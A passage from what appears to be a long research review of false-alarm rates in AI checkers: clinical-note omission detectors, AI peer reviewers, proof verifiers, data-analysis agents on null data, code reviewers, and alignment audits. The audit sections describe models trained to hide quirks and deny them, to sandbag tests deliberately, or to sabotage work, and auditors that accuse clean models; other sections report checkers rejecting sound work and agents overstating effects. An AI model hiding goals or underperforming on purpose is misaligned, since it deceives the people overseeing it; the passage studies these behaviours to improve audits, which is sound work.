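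Both the pipeline and the single prompt still miss most omissions. They do worst when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note, for example when a finding is missing from the examination section but still mentioned in the assessment. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

The low false-alarm rates are based on 112 notes, of which the pipeline flagged 3 and the prompt flagged 7, so the 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 8% for the pipeline and 3% to 12% for the prompt. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. This probably didn't inflate the pipeline's detection rate, which was slightly higher (27.8%) on the omissions they had not used to choose its rule.

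### Why these false-alarm rates are upper bounds

The researchers checked that each clean note contained every fact on their list, but the list may not include everything in the transcript. A judge that makes its own list can notice that the note omits a fact missing from the researchers' list, and the test will count this real omission as a false alarm.

This may have happened with the only clean note that the pipeline flagged in a held-out part of the test. A physician on the research team reviewed this note and nine others on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. The researchers still count the flag as a false alarm, and the physician later graded the fact as supporting, not critical.

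The uncertainty is greater for real notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier review panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174.

| Method | Detection, constructed notes | False alarms, constructed notes | Detection, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
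| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose because real notes leave out more facts, while the constructed notes have at most one planted gap. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note and 1.1 per constructed note.

Many of the 174 "clean" notes may also have real omissions. The panel confirmed only 6.1% of the possible omissions put to it, compared with 32.2% of the possible wrong doses. Some of its rejections were reasonable, since in about a quarter of a sample of 40, the note stated the supposedly missing fact elsewhere. But a panel this strict probably also cleared some notes that lack something important.

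By the formula for hidden defects, hidden omissions in 40% of the supposedly clean notes would explain the whole rise in the pipeline's false-alarm rate from 2.7% to 22.4%. This assumes that its true false-alarm rate is still 2.7% and that it finds hidden omissions as often as confirmed ones. The equivalent share for the single prompt is 48%. These shares are high but possible, because the share of notes with something reportable depends heavily on the standard for what to report. The true false-alarm rates on real notes could therefore be far below the measured ones.

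The pipeline's detection rate of 52% may also overstate how often it found the confirmed omission. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, but a rough comparison of the wording suggests that it named the confirmed fact in only 34 of them. Counting only those would reduce the rate to 39%.

A hospital could use its own notes to set a stricter cut-off. With a new cut-off chosen using the real notes, the single prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the notes the panel had cleared.

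### Untouched copies of scientific papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measures false complaints using 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. The researchers planted 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, at three levels of severity. A subtle mathematical error might reverse the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one might equate quantities with different units. Each preprint had one clean copy and three altered copies, most of which contained four errors.

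The researchers tested twelve reviewers, including three general-purpose models that each received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. They also tested Skepthical, their own system, which retrieves cited papers and uses software to check mathematics and numbers.

GPT-4.1 extracted the clear complaints from the review of each clean copy, leaving out tentative ones. Panels of models or automatic checks then classified each complaint as confirmed, false or ambiguous. The study's "false-positive rate" is the share of these complaints that were false. This is a false-discovery share, so it doesn't show how many clean papers received a false complaint.

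| Field and reviewer | Planted errors detected | Clean-copy flags judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| Astrophysics: Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81.1% | 13.0% |
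| Machine learning: GPT-5.5, short prompt | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Machine learning: Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.1% | 3.5% |

Two small open-weight reviewers detected almost nothing and had the highest false shares. The other nine systems were all below 9% on astrophysics, and six of them were below 10% on machine learning. However, a system can have a low share because it is cautious. Claude with the short prompt had the lowest share on astrophysics partly because it made almost no complaints about mathematics or numbers, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the planted errors.

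The share of complaints that are false can also rise while authors receive fewer false complaints. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints with the short prompt, of which 12 were false. With the long prompt it made 69, of which 9 were false. The average fell from 0.8 false complaints per paper to 0.6, but the false share rose from 9% to 13% because the long prompt had mainly removed general complaints, which were rarely wrong.

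Even when few of a system's complaints are false, a larger share of papers can receive a false one. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and three were false. If those three were about different papers, 20% of the papers received a false complaint, although only 2.8% of the complaints were false.

The other 103 complaints were confirmed or ambiguous, so the clean copies had no planted errors but did have others. The study counts ambiguous complaints in the total but not as false, which favors the reviewers.

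Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% about machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general complaints. False mathematical complaints made up half of all false complaints in both fields. Yet GPT-5.5 with the long prompt detected 91.1% of the planted mathematical errors in machine learning. A reviewer can evidently find most planted errors and still raise many objections to sound mathematics.

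The 67% figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false. The module could be wrong about notation or assumptions that are hard to convert into algebra. It may also favour Skepthical, whose mathematical complaints come from the same module. The only human check covered one paper and tested only detection, so it doesn't show how many of these complaints were false.

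### Valid proofs of research problems

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested AI checkers on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Experts had judged 10 of the proofs invalid and 11 valid, though some of the valid ones had minor gaps.

Sun's agent divides a proof into small steps and tries to write out the full argument for each. It lists the proof's own assumptions, the theorems taken from elsewhere and the trivial facts, and it needs a proof or a source for each outside theorem. It can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, and a separate prompt then asks it to reconsider. It accepts the proof only if it can verify every step, and it rejects the proof if it stops making progress, even if it has found no error.

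The comparison methods used GPT-5.4 directly or through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent was better than the sentence-by-sentence method at catching invalid proofs, but it wrongly rejected more valid ones, three out of 11. Both methods scored 18 out of 21 overall. With so few valid proofs, three rejections are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 10% to 57%.

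Sun says the simpler methods rejected valid proofs because of imaginary gaps or standard notation, whereas the agent's rejections were "pedantic hyper-rigor" about assumptions that experts leave unstated. Two of the proofs the agent rejected were for the same problem. Both invert individual diagonal entries of a matrix, which requires those entries to be nonzero. The agent was right that the stated condition allows zeros, but specialists take it for granted that such matrices don't have any.

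The third proof assumed, as specialists in that area normally do, that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The simpler methods rejected this proof too, so the contrast between imaginary gaps and excessive rigour is less clear than Sun suggests. The agent accepted the proof when given the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussions of the problems. That is plausible, but the result also means these proofs don't show that a step-by-step agent is necessary.

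### Larger tests of mathematical solutions

Larger studies of mathematical checking often can't provide a clear false-alarm rate for correct proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to match target grades from 0 to 7, producing 48 solutions. A solution with a target of 7 would presumably have no errors, but the main results measure agreement with human grades across the whole set, so they don't show how often a model takes marks off a perfect solution.

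They do show that models can be too generous. With a reference solution and marking scheme, three of four models graded 1.4 to 2.2 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.6 points too low. These averages can hide false findings, because a model might miss a serious error in one proof and report a small one that doesn't exist in another.

The reference solution can also change a model's strictness. On a separate set of AI-generated solutions, Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off graded 1.5 points too high with the reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.4 points too low without them. A test that gives the grader the reference solution may therefore greatly underestimate how harshly the grader will judge new work.

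*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters as checkers of both correct and incorrect solutions from nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku and science questions. Larger models wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions, but in some settings they also accepted more wrong ones, particularly those from their own model family. Their overall accuracy improved, so leniency alone doesn't explain the lower rate of wrongful rejection, but that rate overstates how much better they were at checking.

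In the study, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the student reached it through a mistake that happened to cancel out. A checker that reports the mistake is then scored as raising a false alarm. The study therefore can't replace a set of proofs whose reasoning experts have checked. Huang and colleagues' Olympiad solutions are closer to such a set, although some that received full marks had critical flaws.

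The study's main measure also gives wrongful rejection little weight. "Verifier gain" is how much accuracy improves if a solver keeps generating solutions until the checker accepts one. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time. A checker that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 82%. A checker that rejects half of the correct solutions but accepts only 5% of wrong ones raises it to 94%. The second checker is better when another attempt takes little effort, but a mathematician whose correct proof is rejected may lose weeks looking for an error.

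### How the standard of "wrong" changes the rate

The pipeline flagged 2.7% of clean clinical notes when only a missing critical fact counted as a problem, and 35.7% when a missing supporting fact did too. Which standard to use is partly a clinical question, because a concise note can properly leave out things the patient said. What counts as critical can also change. Of ten facts that had triggered flags, the physician rated only one critical at first, but six after a second look with more context. The physician considered all ten clinically material.

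A complaint about a scientific paper counts as false only if the panel or an automatic check clearly rejects it, while the omission test counts any flag on a clean note as false. Under the omission test's rule, all 106 of Skepthical's complaints about the clean astrophysics papers would count as false, instead of three. The pipeline's 22.4% false-alarm rate on real clinical notes would probably fall if a panel reviewed its flags in the same way as the complaints about papers.

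In mathematics, experts can accept a proof that relies on an assumption everyone in the field shares. If an unstated assumption counted as an error, the three valid proofs that Sun's agent rejected would become defect items, and the agent would have no false alarms. The agent's objections are a nuisance to a specialist but would be useful to someone converting the proofs into Lean, where every assumption has to be explicit.

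The rates also have different denominators. The pipeline flagged 2.7% of clean notes and Sun's agent rejected 27% of valid proofs, but Skepthical's 2.8% is the share of its complaints about clean astrophysics papers that were false. As many as 20% of those papers may have received a false complaint, so the roughly tenfold difference between 2.8% and 27% may overstate the gap between papers and proofs. A fairer comparison would count the documents in each field that received at least one complaint a specialist rejects, and give each system the specialist's standard before it starts.

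## Null data and models with nothing hidden

The absence cases for open-ended searches are null data, which contain no effect, and models in which nobody has planted a behaviour. An analyst with a dataset has more freedom than a proofreader, who works through a document somebody else chose. The analyst decides which columns to compare, which records to leave out and which statistical model to fit, and each new attempt is another chance to mistake noise for a pattern. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour in an AI model has even more freedom, because the auditor can ask the model anything.

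### The false discovery rate

Suppose an agent tests a drug separately in five age groups. The second column below lists the p-values from smallest to largest. At the usual 5% level, the agent would report an effect in four of the groups.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.0167 |
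| 4 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) gives each p-value a limit equal to its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. The analyst finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then accepts every result up to and including that rank. Here that is rank 3, so the procedure accepts three effects, including the second, which misses its own limit. Holm's stricter correction starts at rank 1 and stops at the first failure, so it accepts only one effect.

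Holm's correction limits the chance of making any false discovery. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported effects that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the study and counted as zero when the analyst reports nothing. If the tests are independent, the procedure keeps this average at or below 5%. The share in any one study can be much higher, such as 33% when one of three reported effects is false.

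On null data, every discovery is false, so the share of discoveries that are false is 100% if the analyst reports anything and zero otherwise. The false discovery rate is the average of this share, so on null data it equals the chance of reporting anything, which is the false-alarm rate. A procedure that keeps the false discovery rate below 5% on all data will therefore raise a false alarm on fewer than 5% of null datasets.

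Both corrections require a count of every test the agent ran. If the agent had run 50 tests and left out 45 with p-values above 0.05, the limits for the first four results would be a tenth as large and none of the results would pass. An agent that fits a model, rejects the result and tries another may not keep this count.

### Forecasting returns that have no pattern

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) let four agents decide how to search and how much evidence to require. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. At most one predictor had any real link to the returns, and in 110 of the 350 samples none did. The agent could make up to 40 calls to run code or record a model, and then had to say whether its forecast would beat the average of past returns. The instructions allowed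 it to conclude that no forecast would, and did not set a significance level.

Liu compared the agents with a conventional regression test of the eight predictors and the recent average return, using Holm's correction at the 5% level. The table shows how often each reported a positive result when there was no true predictor, and when a weak one explained 1% of the variation in returns.

| | No predictor | Weak predictor | Detection compared with a matched test |
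|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | −10 or +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 or −1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | −3 or +11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | −42 or −26 |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | |

The agents reported a positive result in 16% to 42% of 80 null samples. They were wrong less often than an analyst who simply reported the best of the eight predictors whenever it looked significant before correction, who would have been wrong in 51% of the same samples.

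Opus and Terra detected the weak predictor more often than the test did, but also raised far more false alarms. For a fairer comparison, Liu loosened the test until its false-alarm rate matched each agent's, once using a large set of new simulations and once using the agents' own samples. The last column gives both results. For the three commercial agents, every 95% interval included zero, so their extra detections could come entirely from a lower reporting threshold. Qwen was clearly worse than the test.

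The design favours the test, because the true predictor was always on its list and had a simple linear effect. Agents might do better on patterns that a standard regression would miss. But a positive result counted as a detection even if the agent had chosen the wrong predictor, so some detections may have been false findings.

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions of the three commercial agents, telling them to use a 5% significance level for any claim that a forecast would beat the average and to account for everything they had tried. The agents could choose how to account for it.

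| | False alarms, before and after | Detection, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

(The "before" figures for Sol and Terra come from new runs, because OpenAI might have changed the models since the first experiment.)

Opus seems to have become about as strict as Liu asked. A regression test with a similar false-alarm rate would detect about 39% of the weak predictors, slightly fewer than Opus did. Sol and Terra detected only 6% and 15%, while even a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 25%. A tester who ran only the null samples would have ranked Sol first, although with the added sentence it detected almost none of the weak predictors.

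The agents' findings also depended on what they were told about earlier research. On a separate set of 160 samples, some with a predictor and some without, Opus reported a positive result 32% of the time when told in its instructions that success was very unlikely, and 61% when told that research had found a real signal. Sol's rate rose from 19% to 59% and Terra's from 34% to 87%.

A researcher can let the agent search and then test its forecast on data the agent has not seen, which avoids relying on the agent's standard of evidence. When Liu did this with a standard forecasting test, at most 5% of the null samples gave a positive result. But the test detected only 25% to 28% of the weak predictors, partly because it had just 360 months of new data.

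### Shuffled versions of real datasets

Simulated returns are simple, whereas a real dataset has familiar variable names and an expected answer. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) made null versions of 11 published datasets by shuffling each column independently. One dataset is for testing whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The shuffled version contains the same skin tones and card counts, but no longer matches them to the same players.

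GPT-5.2-Codex analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times shuffled, answering on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). The researchers varied details that shouldn't matter, for example by hiding the column names or adding irrelevant columns. In a fifth of the runs, the question began with a claim that the answer was yes, and in another fifth, with a claim that it was no.

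The average score on shuffled data was below 32 for every dataset, so the agent usually gave the right answer. Rewolinski and colleagues report that it sometimes gave a strong "yes", but not how often. From the averages and standard deviations, at most 4 of the 100 shuffled runs can have scored above 50 for five of the datasets. For two others, on extramarital affairs and on how children copy a majority, the scores varied so much that nearly half the runs could have.

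One of the two main causes of false "yes" answers was that the agent misread p-values. For example, when asked whether having children reduces affairs, it found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. Its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a difference, but it concluded that the data supported an effect and answered 80.

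In others, the agent tried several analyses and relied on the most significant. One question was whether age, sex and help from another chimpanzee affect how fast chimpanzees crack nuts. In the shuffled data, sex had a p-value of 0.012 in one model, while age and help had no significant effect. A second model showed no effect of any of the three. The agent answered 60, a weak yes. The result for sex would still have been significant after Holm's correction for three tests, which sets the limit at 0.0167. Including the second model's three tests lowers the limit to 0.0083, and the result is no longer significant.

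Rewolinski and colleagues propose using the shuffled runs to check a conclusion about the original data. The average score on the original data must be reliably above 50, and the original and shuffled scores must overlap by less than 20%. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on whether smaller classes improve school results, averaged 55.8, but its scores overlapped by 28%.

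The researchers take that result as a sign that the "yes" may not come from the data. But the agent averaged only 17.3 on the shuffled version, so it had no general tendency to say "yes". The overlap may instead come from the original runs, whose scores varied widely. In that case the agent is inconsistent on real data, which is a different problem from inventing an effect, though users should still know about it. The inconsistency could go unnoticed in a single run, and on each of the 11 original datasets at least one run gave a "yes".

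### Audits of models with a planted behaviour

In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practising such audits. Each is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, or "quirks", and not to admit it. One quirk is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is flattering every user. Each quirk appears in four models trained in different ways.

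The investigator is an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. Its prompt says that the target has a planted quirk, and later messages tell it to keep looking even if it is certain it has found one. At the end it submits up to ten predictions and succeeds if any matches the quirk.

The success rate under these rules is useful for comparing tools. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with a tool that had the target continue many varied pieces of raw text. Both figures come from the same targets and prompt, so the improvement is good evidence that the tool helps an investigator identify a quirk when there is one.

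The success rate doesn't measure whether the investigator would recognize a model without a quirk. "No quirk" is never the right answer, and a wrong prediction isn't penalized if another is right. An investigator that always submitted descriptions of the same ten quirks from the benchmark would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without talking to any of them. The actual investigator doesn't know the list of quirks, but developers who tuned an agent on the benchmark could teach the agent that list.

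All 56 audit targets in the benchmark have a planted quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the unmodified Llama, but not as an audit target. They measured how often it showed each behaviour, to confirm that training had strengthened the quirks, and compared it with some of the trained models to look for side effects.

Some of their results still suggest how false findings arise. One tool alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest. Targets often responded by claiming misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator's success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

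Other unexpected findings were real. A model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour nobody had planted and found that some target models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. The researchers traced this to an error in their training data, corrected it and repeated the experiments. The other unplanted behaviours the scanning model flagged appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further attempts to reproduce them. Auditors of supposedly clean models would need similar checks before counting every unplanted behaviour as a false finding.

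### Unmodified models under suspicion

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes the test that AuditBench lacks. It reports how well an AI auditor could identify a hidden quirk from a model's answers to up to 50 questions. The auditor had no list of possible quirks and could conclude that there was none. The targets included an untrained Llama 70B model and a model distilled from a benign "teacher", meaning that it learned from the teacher's outputs.

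When the target was questioned directly, the auditor attributed a quirk to the untrained model in 92% of trials with 50 answers, and to the benign student in 82%. It typically decided that the model had a secret goal of maximizing user engagement. Two other prompts for the target lowered the rate for the untrained model to 51% and 47%. Even at the lowest rate, the auditor still accused a clean model about half the time, although it was allowed to answer "none".

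The researchers point out that the usual accusation was vague and could apply to most models. A human reader might dismiss it for that reason, and an audit that required a specific, repeatable behaviour would probably have a lower false-alarm rate. The trials also reused the same questions and answers, so they can't show how the rate varies across clean models.

Games with human auditors have also included clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some benign and some that "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test. To win, a second team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every benign model. The second condition penalizes a team for suspecting every model, but it is lenient, because a team could rate a benign model at 50% and still win.

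Anthropic used three models trained to sabotage its work and two benign ones, and asked a human auditor with an AI assistant to predict which were the sabotaging models. Two benign models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, even if the auditor clears both.

### Testing an accusation on new answers

An auditor who finds a suspicious answer can check whether it is part of a pattern. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each suspected behaviour as a statistical hypothesis. For example, "the model writes long summaries" becomes "when asked to summarize a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words over 20% of the time." The auditor can then test the hypothesis on new answers.

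The researchers first tried five methods, some adapted from work by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which AI agents searched for patterns and decided for themselves what they had found. The tasks were harmless, such as finding dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, or prompts that make an image generator favour certain colours of cat. The methods' false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 100%.

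Their first remedy spends half of the questions on the search and the other half on testing whatever it found. This keeps the answers that suggested a pattern from also confirming it. The results then go through a relative of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure called eBH, which uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the suspected behaviour does not exist, and larger values are stronger evidence against chance. Madras and colleagues convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

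E = κ*p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5.

For *K* hypotheses and a target rate of α, eBH finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *K*/(*k*α), and accepts the top *k*. With five hypotheses and a target of 10%, a behaviour that passes alone needs an e-value of 50, or a p-value of 0.0001. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit would be 0.02. (The researchers use an improved version of eBH that is less demanding.)

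eBH is strict, but its guarantee holds even if the tests depend on one another, which matters in an audit because suspected behaviours often overlap. A tester can also multiply the e-values from successive batches of new answers, so two batches that each have a p-value of 0.01 give a combined e-value of 25. In the experiments, eBH brought the false discovery rate of the five methods down to around the 10% target, but it reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

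Part of the loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. A tester who allows for 100 and tests only 20 applies limits five times stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which corrects for the number it actually tests. It picks a hypothesis, collects a batch of answers, updates the e-value and selects what to test next. It stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value reaches a set level or after a set number of batches.

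An agent that could read the answers while choosing what to test might bias the final count, so in its standard form DISCO shows the agent only which broad range each e-value is in. The guarantee also requires valid p-values and a tested system that doesn't change or remember earlier questions. In the version the researchers used, the guarantee depends on a further condition, which they expect to hold about 97% of the time. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same target, and its measured rate stayed within 10%.

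Nobody has a full list of a real model's behaviours, so the researchers estimated these rates by trying to reproduce each discovery with 100 new questions. A discovery could pass this check and still depend on how the system writes its questions. The researchers did not include a target known to have none of the behaviours. On such a target, the guarantee would limit the false-alarm rate to about 10%, because every discovery would be false.

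The untrained Llama could serve as that target, but first the auditor would have to turn the accusation into something measurable. "It secretly wants to maximize user engagement" might become "it ends more of its answers with a question than other models of its size do". If new answers don't show this pattern, the auditor should drop the claim. If they do, the auditor has found a real habit, though not a hidden goal, since a model may ask questions because its developers thought users would find them helpful.

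## What raises and lowers the rate of false findings

A developer can try to reduce false findings by changing the prompt, giving the system more time, adding a second check or training the model differently. Any of these changes may only raise the threshold for reporting a problem, so that the system also misses more defects. Or it may make the system better at telling whether a defect is present, which reduces false findings without those extra misses.

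Suppose a developer tells system A to report only problems it can support, and its false alarms on the 100 absence cases fall from 60 to 30. The absence cases alone can't show whether A only raised its threshold for reporting or also changed in its ability to tell sound code from faulty code. Under the equal-variance signal-detection model, a higher threshold alone would lower A's detection rate from 95% to about 81%. If the new rate is 90%, A has become better at telling the two apart, and if it is 70%, A has become worse.

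Youden's J would not show the difference, because it rises in all three cases, from 0.35 to 0.60, 0.51 and 0.40. The tester has to compare the new detection rate with the rate expected from a threshold change. This requires a fairly large set, since even with 100 defect items, the 95% interval around a measured rate of 81% runs from about 72% to 87%.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Developers often ask a model to explain its verdict, hoping this will make it more careful. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* on more than 700 short programming tasks from three collections, pairing a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models read the requirement and the code, without any tests, and judged whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for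 an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

The table gives results on HumanEval, one of the three collections. Each cell gives the share of correct programs the model rejected, then the share of buggy programs it rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 98% | 59% / 100% | 73% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 98% | 34% / 99% | 36% / 99% |
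| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 91% | 23% / 93% | 34% / 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 93% | 31% / 85% | 49% / 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 83% | 87% / 93% | 84% / 94% |

Asking for a fix made all five models reject more correct programs in all three collections than asking only for a verdict did. On MBPP, the largest collection, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 88%. Asking for an explanation but not a fix had mixed effects. It made Mistral reject fewer correct programs in every collection, but on HumanEval Mistral also accepted about twice as many buggy ones.

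For the stronger models, most of this looks like a change in the threshold for rejecting a program. With a small correction for the perfect detection rates, GPT-4o's d′ on HumanEval is 2.6 for the verdict alone, 2.5 with an explanation and 2.1 with a fix. Claude's stays between 2.6 and 2.7. The fix request may have made GPT-4o somewhat worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones, but GPT-4o missed so few bugs under any prompt that this is hard to measure. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o missed four fewer bugs on HumanEval and rejected 77 more correct programs.

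More careful reasoning is an unlikely cause, because both longer prompts ask for the verdict first. Unless a model reasons before it answers, it has already given its verdict when it starts to explain. The request for a fix may instead imply that something needs fixing. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected the program while its explanation described sound code.

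When Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, almost half claimed broadly that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would expose the supposed fault. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The explanations for correct rejections were also unreliable. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected every buggy program but named the right type of bug in only 59% of them.

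Other wording changes have had similar effects. When FixedBench's reproduce-first instruction also allowed agents to leave the code alone, it reduced edits to both correct and wrong fixes. The significance-level sentence in Liu's forecasting test reduced both false alarms and detections. The effect of the rewritten tickets in FaulT-Bench is harder to classify, because the rewrites of the false tickets can't show whether the agents' threshold or their discrimination changed.

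### Pressing for more bugs

When an AI reviewer searches for more bugs, it can also invent more. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code and marked whether each contained a hallucinated bug or a nitpick.

The paper explains the need for separate labels by comparing two critiques of the same program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two trivial points and no errors. Giving each critique a single score requires deciding how many false claims would offset describing a serious bug. Separate labels make that decision unnecessary, but on altered code they measure the share of critiques that contain an invented bug, not a false-alarm rate.

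In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used similar labels to measure the effect of making an agent look again. They took 174 known bugs from SWE-bench Verified and traced each one to the pull request that had introduced it. One agent reviewed each pull request in a single pass, while another used Reflexion, a method in which the agent rereads the code and revises its review. They told this second agent that its earlier review had probably missed important bugs and that it should keep doubtful findings. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each comment as a description of the known bug, another valid suggestion or noise.

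Reflexion found more of the known bugs, but a larger share of its comments was noise. That share rose from 16% to 34% for GPT-5.2 and from 26% to 52% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers suspect that the smaller model struggles to conclude that there is nothing more to find.

The same team's follow-up, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), does not confirm this. It repeated the comparison on the 174 pull requests, adding two models and two judges. Reflexion again found more known bugs, but this time it also raised the share of useful comments for all four models and with all three judges. Some of the increases were small enough to be chance. The table compares the two studies using the judge they share. Each cell gives the single-pass result, then the Reflexion result.

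| | *CR-Bench* | *CR-Bench-v2* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, known bugs found | 27.0% → 32.8% | 26.4% → 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, useful comments | 83.6% → 66.1% | 81.7% → 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, known bugs found | 18.4% → 27.6% | 21.3% → 28.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, useful comments | 74.3% → 47.7% | 74.8% → 78.5% |

The single-pass results are nearly the same in both versions, so the disagreement is over Reflexion's comments. *CR-Bench-v2* does not explain it. The new judge prompt discourages the "noise" label, but that would probably have raised the single-pass scores too. GPT-5.2's improvement also appears with a stricter judge prompt, so the comments themselves probably changed. The first version's figures imply that Reflexion with GPT-5.2 made about 1,100 comments, while the second gives about 1,600. The agent in the second version is also instructed not to repeat issues it has already raised, which may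 have removed some of the noise.

Neither version includes clean pull requests, so neither can measure how often the extra pass makes an agent report problems in sound code. Even if the share of useful comments rises, the number of useless ones can rise too, because the agent may comment more often.

The share also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's single-pass comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 36.6% of them useful. Three human experts who labelled 60 comments also disagreed often, with pairs choosing the same label between 48% and 75% of the time.

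The SBVUL test does include patched twins, so it gives a better idea of how effort affects false findings. If anything, extra effort made Opus 5.5 slightly better at telling the vulnerable and patched versions apart, though the difference may be due to chance.

### Filtering alarms at Tencent

A second check can remove false findings after the first system has made them. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, using alarms from BkCheck, a rule-based analyser that the Chinese technology company Tencent runs on its own code. Tencent's developers and reviewers had already examined the alarms by hand, taking 10 to 20 minutes on each. The researchers kept 433 alarms: 328 false ones, which are absence cases for the second check, and 105 real bugs, which are defect items.

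The researchers tried several kinds of filter with four language models. These are some of the results for Qwen-3-Coder:

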